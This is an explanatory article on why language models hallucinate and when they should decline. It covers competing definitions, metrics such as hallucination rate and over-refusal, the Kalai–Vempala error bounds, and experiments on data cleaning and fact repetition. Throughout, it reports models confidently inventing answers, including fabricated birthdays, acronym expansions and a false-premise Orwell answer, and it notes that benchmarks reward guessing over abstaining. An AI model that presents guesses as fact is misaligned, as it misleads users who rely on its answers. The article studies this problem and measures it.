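# Why cleaner data, aligned objectives and fine-tuning do not guarantee that a language model declines when it should

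## What is a hallucination, and when should a model decline to answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, a term from psychology for perceiving something that is absent.

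In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model lacked the fact, and it answered anyway. Developers work mostly on the first problem by cleaning the training data, adjusting the training objective to favour true or well-liked answers, and fine-tuning on good examples. Evidence is needed to tell whether this work also solves the second problem, answering without knowing.

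### Rival definitions

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the announcement of the same paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader scheme with two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions, a supplied document or the model's own earlier steps. The survey's example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the document names the Great Lakes region. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers both types with a single definition, in which a hallucination is an inaccurate internal model of some reference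 "world", in a form the user can observe.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put more weight on tone. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and exclude replies that admit uncertainty, because the admission warns the reader to check. Few researchers have made this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the distinction matters, but only four had made it in their own work.

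To decide when a model should decline, we need a definition that keeps that distinction. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, so "I don't know" is never a hallucination, even when it is unhelpful.

### Right, wrong and declined

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means giving no definite answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

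*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts as abstention any reply that refrains from answering directly, whether it admits ignorance, adds caveats or points to the part of the question that has no answer. A refusal followed by a guess is one borderline case, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls partial abstention.

Models also decline requests because they are harmful, whether or not the model has the answer. This is called safety refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used matched prompts to compare it with refusal from ignorance. For example, a model should admit ignorance when asked for the phone number of an invented person, but refuse on privacy grounds when the person is real and private. The replies look much alike, and the internal mechanisms overlap.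 In the models studied, both kinds of refusal shared a general signal, and signals specific to ignorance or to harm became distinct mainly in the later layers. Wen and colleagues call both kinds "abstention". Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety refusals, and their narrower usage suits a question about knowledge, because a count that mixes the two is a poor measure of whether a model recognises its own ignorance.

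### When a model should decline

Most questions for which a definite answer is a mistake fall into five kinds. The last four examples come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

- The model never learned the fact. Kalai's birthday has a correct answer, but a model cannot work it out from anything else it has read.
- Nobody can answer the question. No one yet knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
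- The question rests on a false premise. Asked when George Orwell wrote "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer", a novel by Mark Twain, the small open model OLMo 7B Instruct replied that Orwell began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939.
- The question leaves out a necessary detail. An owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, and does not mention the dog's weight.
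- The answer has changed since training. The current audience score of the latest season of "The Rings of Power" on the review site Rotten Tomatoes keeps moving after a model's training data end.

A good abstention usually gives the user more than "I don't know". When asked about the Rotten Tomatoes score, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B explained that it had no live data and told the user where to look. A good response to the dog's owner would ask for the dog's weight, and a good response to the Orwell question would correct the mistake in it.

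An annotator can label the last four kinds by looking at the question and, for the changed answer, at the date the model's training data end. The first kind is harder to label because it depends on what a particular model knows. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, define "knowing" as being able to give the correct answer, which is the usual working definition. This definition is imprecise because a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Kim and colleagues asked models the same questions in up to 30 paraphrases and found that some wrong answers became right under a different wording, while others stayed wrong under every one. They call the first group semantic illusions and the second confabulations. The knowledge is plausibly missing only in the second group, and even there another paraphrase might bring it out.

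Appropriate refusal means declining the questions that the model would get wrong or that have no answer, and answering the rest. A model can fail by answering too often or by declining too often.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a chatbot in a fairly standard sequence of stages. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, explains what each stage contributes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code for every stage.

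Pretraining is the first and longest stage, taking about 47 of the 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed. The model learns to predict the next word in a body of text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and gains most of its factual knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Verma notes that it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists. Data cleaning also happens at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across the whole collection and gave better documents more weight, then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.

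In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers to imitate. Each training step raises the probability of the next word in the example answer. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts.

Developers then use preference training to align the objective with human preference. This training pushes the model towards responses that are ranked higher by people, or by a second model trained to predict people's judgements. Verma warns that this second model can reward flattery and padding.

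The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes attempts at a task, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This aligns the objective with truth, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Real pipelines are less orderly than this sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, put its R1 model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice.

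### Indirect and direct measures

Cleaner data, better-aligned objectives and fine-tuning on good answers are indirect measures. They are meant to make a model's output more correct, but they neither teach nor enforce a decision to abstain. A direct measure explicitly targets that decision.

Wen and colleagues' notation makes the contrast between indirect and direct measures exact. A model *f* takes a question *x* and produces a response *y*. A second function, *r*(*x*, *y*), determines whether the user receives that response. A value of 0 means answer, 1 means abstain, and values in between mean partial abstention. Their *r* depends on three scores: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response are ethically acceptable. Indirect measures improve *f*, while direct measures build or improve *r*, either as a separate component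 or as behavior trained into the model itself.

Measures at the same stage of training can be direct or indirect. Fine-tuning on expert answers is indirect, but fine-tuning becomes direct when developers first replace a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know", as in one of the methods that Wen and colleagues survey. A reward for correct answers is also indirect unless it deliberately ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. Other direct measures need no training and instead have the system compute a confidence score for each answer and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold.

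### Measuring errors and refusals

Suppose a model faces *N* questions that all have answers, and gets *R* right, gets *W* wrong and declines *D*.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | *R* / *N* |
| Error rate | *W* / *N* |
| Hallucination rate | *W* / (*W* + *D*) |
| Abstention recall | Share of the questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains |
| Over-refusal | Abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly |

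The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model did not get right. This definition follows *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which also includes partly correct answers in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) keeps that paper's formula. OpenAI instead treats the hallucination rate as the error rate, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Under the definition in the table, the same results give 75/76, or 99%, and 26/78, or 33%.

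A simple identity links the measures:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Errors can therefore fall in two ways. The model can answer more questions correctly, or it can decline more of those it cannot answer.

Abstention recall also has more than one formula. Kirichenko and colleagues count only questions that annotators labelled as calling for abstention. Wen and colleagues list a formula that adds to the denominator every answerable question the model got wrong, on the reasoning that it should have declined those too. But declining such a question does not increase the numerator, so this second formula measures the first of the five cases above poorly.

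"Over-refusal" also has an established meaning in safety research. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses it to mean declining when a safe and helpful reply is possible, such as refusing to answer "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" The knowledge sense is harder to measure because it depends on what the model would have answered. Pan and colleagues therefore run the test twice, first allowing the model to decline and then requiring it to answer the questions it declined. A correct answer on the second pass shows that the model over-refused on the first.

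### The same number of errors, three ways

A model can give fewer wrong answers without its hallucination rate changing. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It gets 400 right, gets 540 wrong and declines 60. After better training, it gets 600 right, gets 360 wrong and declines 40. Wrong answers have fallen by a third, and users would prefer the second model. But the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined, is 540/600 before and 360/400 after, or 90% both times. The model has more knowledge, but when it fails to give the right answer, it is still just as likely to give a wrong one instead of declining.

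Two other changes to the original model also result in 360 errors. In the first, the model learns nothing new but declines 240 of the 600 questions it cannot answer. In the second, it declines 40% of all questions at random.

| | Original | Better training | Declines selectively | Declines at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 600 | 400 | 240 |
| Wrong | 540 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Declined | 60 | 40 | 240 | 400 |
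| Error rate | 54% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 90% | 60% | 47% |
| Over-refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

(The first three columns assume that the model would have got every declined question wrong.)

The last column shows why a low hallucination rate is evidence of appropriate refusal only alongside a low number of over-refusals. Random refusal gives the lowest rate in the table, although the model uses no judgement and withholds 160 answers it could have given correctly. A model that declined everything would have a rate of 0%. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to avoid this weakness. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong, so declining more often does not by itself raise it.

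Training cannot solve the problem by raising accuracy to 100%. OpenAI points out that some questions have no determinable answer, because the information is unavailable or the wording is ambiguous, and a model will always receive some of these questions.

The arithmetic shows only that errors and refusals can change independently. In practice they might change together, since a model that learns more about the world could also get better at recognising what it has not learned. The claim to test is that a model can make fewer errors without getting better at declining when it should. The claim would be doubtful if models that gained accuracy through indirect measures alone also usually bluffed less on the questions they still could not answer, without refusing more of those they could.

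## Why does a model trained only on true text still make things up?

Language models invent falsehoods that nobody ever wrote, so cleaning their training text would not prevent all hallucination. The most familiar explanation, that models repeat falsehoods from that text, covers only some cases. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model pretrained on entirely accurate text will still invent falsehoods, at a rate close to the share of facts that the text mentions only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and are free to abstain. Their *Nature* article is the published version of the 2025 preprint that used Kalai's birthday as its opening example.

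A model trained only on true text still makes things up because pretraining rewards good prediction, and a model can predict well yet generate false sentences. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a model that uses the same probabilities to write such a sentence from scratch will combine a person, a dish, a place and a day that are plausible together and almost never match a real lunch.

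### Using a language model as a judge

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model that writes statements can also serve as a classifier that judges them. If the classifier must make many mistakes, the model must also write many errors.

The proof needs a few symbols:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each.
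- *p* is the distribution of the training text, so *p*(*x*) is how often the text *x* occurs. The training text is free of errors, so *p*(*E*) = 0.
- *p̂* is the model's distribution, so *p̂*(*x*) is how often the model writes *x*.
- err is the model's error rate, *p̂*(*E*).

Suppose half the items in a test come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The classifier accepts an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

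Theorem 1 (Corollary 1 in the preprint) holds for any model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, equals |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of texts that the classifier accepts. It measures the difference between the share of the model's output that falls above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

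The proof covers each kind of classification mistake separately, starting with the case where the classifier accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. So the model writes that error more than twice as often as it occurs in the test.

Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid texts. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the share of training text at or below the threshold is twice the share of test items misclassified this way. The share of the model's output at or below the threshold is the same to within δ. Valid texts contribute very little to that share, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

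The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose the training distribution consists of the correct birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common, and the model has seen only 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 wrong ones. The model gives each memorised birthday a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every date for the 200 unseen people. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, just below 20% because one guess in 365 is right.

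### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is informative only if δ is small. This is a condition on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. A small δ requires much less than this, because δ compares the model with the training text at a single threshold. Even a model with no knowledge can meet the condition. In the example above, a model that gave all 365,000 statements the same probability would have a δ of zero and an error rate of 99.7%.

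Standard pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, changing *s* slightly in one direction would therefore lower the loss. A large model can easily learn such a simple adjustment, so training should make δ small.

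This argument is about what training tends to do, so it needs evidence from real models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related property in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where confidence is 70%. Base models came reliably close to calibration when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. The experiments did not measure δ itself, which compares a model's output with its training text. The results still support the argument, because Nakkiran and colleagues predicted them from the same idea that pretraining makes all the easy improvements to the loss.

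A calibrated model can still make things up. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it gives every date the same low probability, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But the user sees only one date drawn from those probabilities, in a sentence as fluent as any other.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Theorem 1 does not specify which statements a classifier will misjudge. OpenAI's summary of the work gives an example using pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no algorithm can learn to predict the birthdays of pets in new photographs, because nothing in a picture indicates the date.

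Kalai and Vempala call facts such as birthdays arbitrary and contrast them with systematic ones. A model that has never read that 572 is less than 120,523 can still work it out from the rules of arithmetic, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. Spelling and grammar are also systematic, which is why large models rarely get them wrong.

For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates their share. If one mention is removed at random from a large sample of birthday mentions, the chance that its person appears nowhere else in the sample equals the share of mentions whose person appears only once. The next mention added to the sample will concern a new person about as often. The number of facts that appear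 exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new to the model.

This is the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala, who call it the monofact estimate, used it in their 2023 bound. With a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate is at least

singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

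where *n* is the number of training documents. Their setting has no questions and no abstentions. The model simply writes documents, each containing at most one fact, and nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. They also constructed a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so no proof could give a much higher floor.

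The third term limits the kinds of claims the bound is useful for. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the 99% bound is uninformative. The bound works for claims like what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, where the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts.

### The bound for questions

Kalai and colleagues removed this restriction and brought in questions and refusals. Theorem 2 is Theorem 1 for a model that responds to a prompt *c*, such as "When was Mia Holdner born?" It reads

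err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|*V*_c| / min|*E*_c| − δ

where *V*_c and *E*_c are the valid and wrong responses to that prompt, and the maximum and minimum run over all prompts. The classifier's threshold becomes 1/min|*E*_c|.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines an arbitrary-facts model, in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text gives this answer with probability α_c and otherwise says "I don't know", which also counts as a valid response. A birthday question therefore has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, the number of training examples.

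Theorem 3 states that any training method produces a model which, with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a correct answer cannot influence the model if the training text never answers the question. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. On average, the classifier will be wrong on half of the test items about unanswered questions, whatever it accepts or rejects. Theorem 2 doubles this error to give the full missing share, which the singleton rate estimates.

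The theorem also has an upper side. There is an efficient way to train a perfectly calibrated model that, again with a probability of at least 99%, has

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|*E*_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*

In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact terms give somewhat lower minimums, which depend on the number of examples. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

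| Training examples (*N*) | Floor for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

So "at least about 20%" is a fair summary for very large collections. For small ones, the theorem guarantees a much lower minimum, although the true rate may still be near 20%.

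The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each. One person in five is a singleton, but the singleton rate is 200/8,200, or 2.4%. The error rate uses the same weighting, because the theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. The model will make more errors than this if users ask mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask mostly about celebrities.

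Country capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. The same model can therefore be reliable on one kind of fact and unreliable on another, even when the data for both are equally clean.

Real facts are seldom as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. Kalai and Vempala point out that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model could make fewer errors by learning such habits. They also concede that documents with several related facts might lower the minimum error rate. The numbers are best read as estimates for one-off details, such as a date in an obituary or a remark in town meeting minutes.

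### Errors that come from a poor model

References to books and articles do not fit the pattern. Authors, publishers and indexes all mention the same work, so references should have a low singleton rate. Yet language models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model rather than the data, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

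The reduction also covers this case. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate of any classifier obtained by setting a threshold on a model of a given design. Since err_iiv in Theorem 2 cannot be lower than opt, every model of that design must err if opt is high.

One clear example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both and gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much text it is trained on.

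Letter counting is a modern example. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. Such models receive text in chunks, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A better model fixed this error without anyone teaching it to decline, but no improvement in design could enable a model to give the right answer for a birthday it has never read.

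The theory also does not cover falsehoods that a model copies from its training text. These add to the errors described so far, and they are the ones that data cleaning can remove.

### Training text that already contains "I don't know"

Putting refusals into the pretraining text for the model to imitate does not remove the lower bound on errors in Theorem 3, which already allows for such refusals. The calibrated model used to prove the theorem's upper bound shows why. It memorises every answer in its training data and abstains on each question as often as the text would. When it doesn't abstain, it gives the right answer if it has seen the question answered, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

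Suppose people answer 90% of birthday questions and decline the other 10%, and the model has seen answers to 80% of the questions. It will then decline 10% of the questions it could have answered and 10% of those it could not. This matches how often people decline, but the model's refusals don't depend on what it knows, so it still gives a wrong date for 18% of all questions.

If the model declined the same number of questions, but only ones it didn't know, it would answer every question it knew and decline half of the others. Errors would fall to 10% of all questions, but δ would rise from 0 to 0.16 because the model's refusals would no longer match those in the text. Pretraining discourages this change because it rewards the model for declining when people do, and people decline because of gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's.

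Refusals in the data can still help if they are more common on obscure questions, because the data then contains fewer one-off answers and the singleton rate falls. But an obituary writer who knows the date of birth will print it even if no other document contains it.

### Which models escape the bound

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI's preprint describes a slightly more useful system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. Researchers have derived stronger claims of inevitability from the theory of computation, but Theorems 1 to 3 show only that a model cannot be well calibrated to its training text, have gaps in its knowledge of arbitrary facts, and still have a low error rate.

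The example of 1,000 people shows what happens when a model is no longer calibrated. Each model in the table has learned 800 birthdays, and the training text contains no refusals.

| What the model does | δ | Error rate | Known birthdays withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses over all dates for the 200 unseen people | 0 | 19.9% | 0 |
| Settles on one date for each unseen person and always gives it | 0.2 | 19.9% on average | 0 |
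| Declines for the unseen people | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Declines for everyone | 1 | 0% | 800 |

Theorem 1 sets a lower bound on errors only for a model that spreads its guesses. A model that declines appropriately has to be miscalibrated, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". But a model that always gives the same invented date is equally miscalibrated and makes as many errors as the one that spreads its guesses, so miscalibration does not guarantee that a model declines when it should.

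Later training can move a model to any row of this table. Fine-tuning replaces the text that the model has to match, and reinforcement learning replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. Neither keeps δ small relative to the original text. Calibration does suffer in practice. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration they had measured in base models.

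The direction of the change in calibration matters more than its size. In the open models compared in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), instruction tuning led to overconfidence, whichever dataset the developers had used. An overconfident model puts more probability on its answers than their accuracy justifies, which moves it closer to the model that always gives the same invented date, not the one that declines. The experiments measured confidence in multiple-choice answers rather than refusals, so they cannot show how often the models would have abstained if given the chance. They do show that a model can stop meeting the theorem's conditions while becoming more confident.

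Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's setting, which has no questions, and say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and |*U*| the number of unseen statements. They proved that a model that innovates also hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, whether or not it is calibrated. If facts are very rare among unseen statements, nearly everything new that the model writes is false. Their result also removes a limitation of the 2023 work, where one version of the bound weakened as the training data grew, and shows that more data alone does not prevent hallucination in a model that still innovates.

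The proof assumes that the model cannot tell true unseen statements from false ones, so it applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not to arithmetic or sensible inferences from known facts. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the share of new sentences closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the models were tiny, and the judges decided only whether a sentence could pass as a customer review, so the result is weak evidence about factual claims in a modern chatbot. The theorem is more useful for showing that a model can reliably avoid making up arbitrary facts only by repeating what it has read or abstaining.

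A model does not always need more knowledge to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But something in training has to favour abstaining over guessing.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three had been trained further after pretraining, so the bound for pretrained models no longer applied to them, and they could have declined or asked for context. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

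## How far do errors fall when training data are cleaned, repeated or enlarged?

Better training data can greatly reduce a model's errors about facts the data contain, but they help much less with questions about facts the data leave out. The difference is clearest when researchers build the training data themselves, because they then know exactly which facts the model was trained on. Filtering removes false statements that a model might copy, repetition helps it learn facts that the text seldom mentions, and enlargement adds facts that were missing.

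### Errors that remain on clean data

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data with no falsehoods to filter out. The data came from a Google database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each fact appeared once in the training data. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. The researchers then gave a model a subject and a relation, and counted its completion as a hallucination if it matched no correct object.

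The largest, longest-trained model still got about 5% of completions wrong on facts it had read, even though its training set was only 1% of the database, or about 6.5 million facts. When the model always picked the most likely word instead of sampling, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model left out more of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as the tracks on an album. On facts outside the training data, every model got at least 50% of completions wrong. The models had no way to decline, so the experiment did not measure abstention.

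Even the 5% required a model about ten times larger than the guidelines of the time recommended for that much data, and at least 20 passes through the data, when developers usually made one or a few. The extra passes also tended to make models worse at guessing facts they had not read.

### Filtering and deduplication

Ordinary web text contains falsehoods, and recent work on filtering it has had mixed results. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a large enough model, trained for long enough, reached a lower cross-entropy loss when trained on the unfiltered web pool than on any filtered version. This result does not show whether the model trained on unfiltered text also stated more falsehoods.

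*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on contradictory text in which right and wrong answers were equally common. The models gave the truth about 5 percentage points more weight than its frequency alone would justify when the wrong answers followed no learnable pattern, but about 7 points less when they did follow one. Filtering training data therefore probably helps more when it removes consistent falsehoods, such as a popular myth, than when it removes scattered mistakes.

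Developers also delete duplicates. The recipe for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a model small enough to run on a phone, removes exact copies and then passages with nearly the same meaning, which together make up 11.6% of the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that careful deduplication reduces word-for-word memorisation and often improves a model overall. It also reports that repetition reliably increases what a model memorises, so deleting copies could make a model worse at recalling rare facts.

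### Repeating facts

Kalai and Vempala's theorem ties a calibrated model's errors to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that link, starting with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and changed the singleton rate by varying how unevenly they sampled the records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because its lower bound on errors is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

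In one experiment, researchers kept the singleton rate fixed and gave some records extra weight. Doing this for about 6% of the records halved hallucination in some runs. Doing it for every record had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. Copying a whole collection of documents would reduce the number of singletons to zero but add none of the missing birthdays. The singleton rate estimates what is missing only if the mentions are independent of one another.

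Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models had roughly 60 to 770 million parameters. In the smallest, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition cut hallucination by only 8–10% when it came first, and increased it when it came at the end.

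Those figures describe free writing, in which the prompt does not specify a person. Miao and Kearns also prompted the models for particular facts, for example with a name followed by "'s birthday is". In T5-Small, the error rate on these prompts ended up roughly where it was before the repetition, while a model that continued ordinary training kept improving. They attribute this to repetition shifting probability towards statements the model is already confident about. The model then writes more about familiar people, which doesn't help a user who asks about an unfamiliar one. They did not measure how often the models declined to answer.

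A later replication with the same bigram design, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), found a weaker effect. Extra weight on selected records reduced hallucination only modestly and unevenly. Random noise, which developers add to protect personal data, disturbs calibration like the extra weight does, but it increased hallucination.

Repeating a fact in new words works much better than copying it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Each method in the table used about 4 billion words of training text. In Active Reading, the model proposes its own ways to study an article, such as placing events on a timeline, and uses them to write new text.

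| Further training on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The articles contained the answers, so the scores measure how well a model can learn material it will be tested on. Exact copies in the training data can also do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) treats them as a drawback in pretraining and cites earlier work in which repeating a small part of the data made a model worse at predicting new text.

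### Adding and removing facts

Adding facts can increase errors if the model stays the same size. When Hron and colleagues used ten times as much data, models of a given size made more mistakes on it after the same number of passes, because they had more to memorise. Similarly, a model's recall of the original Wikipedia articles in its training set fell sharply when Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many. They restored it by making larger adjustments at each training step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text.

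They then used Active Reading to turn 6 million Wikipedia articles into 1 trillion tokens of training text. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 7.3%, and beat a Llama model 50 times its size, which scored 17.1%. These scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show how many of the other 76.5% were wrong answers and how many were refusals. In an earlier run, a model that was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 wrongly answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

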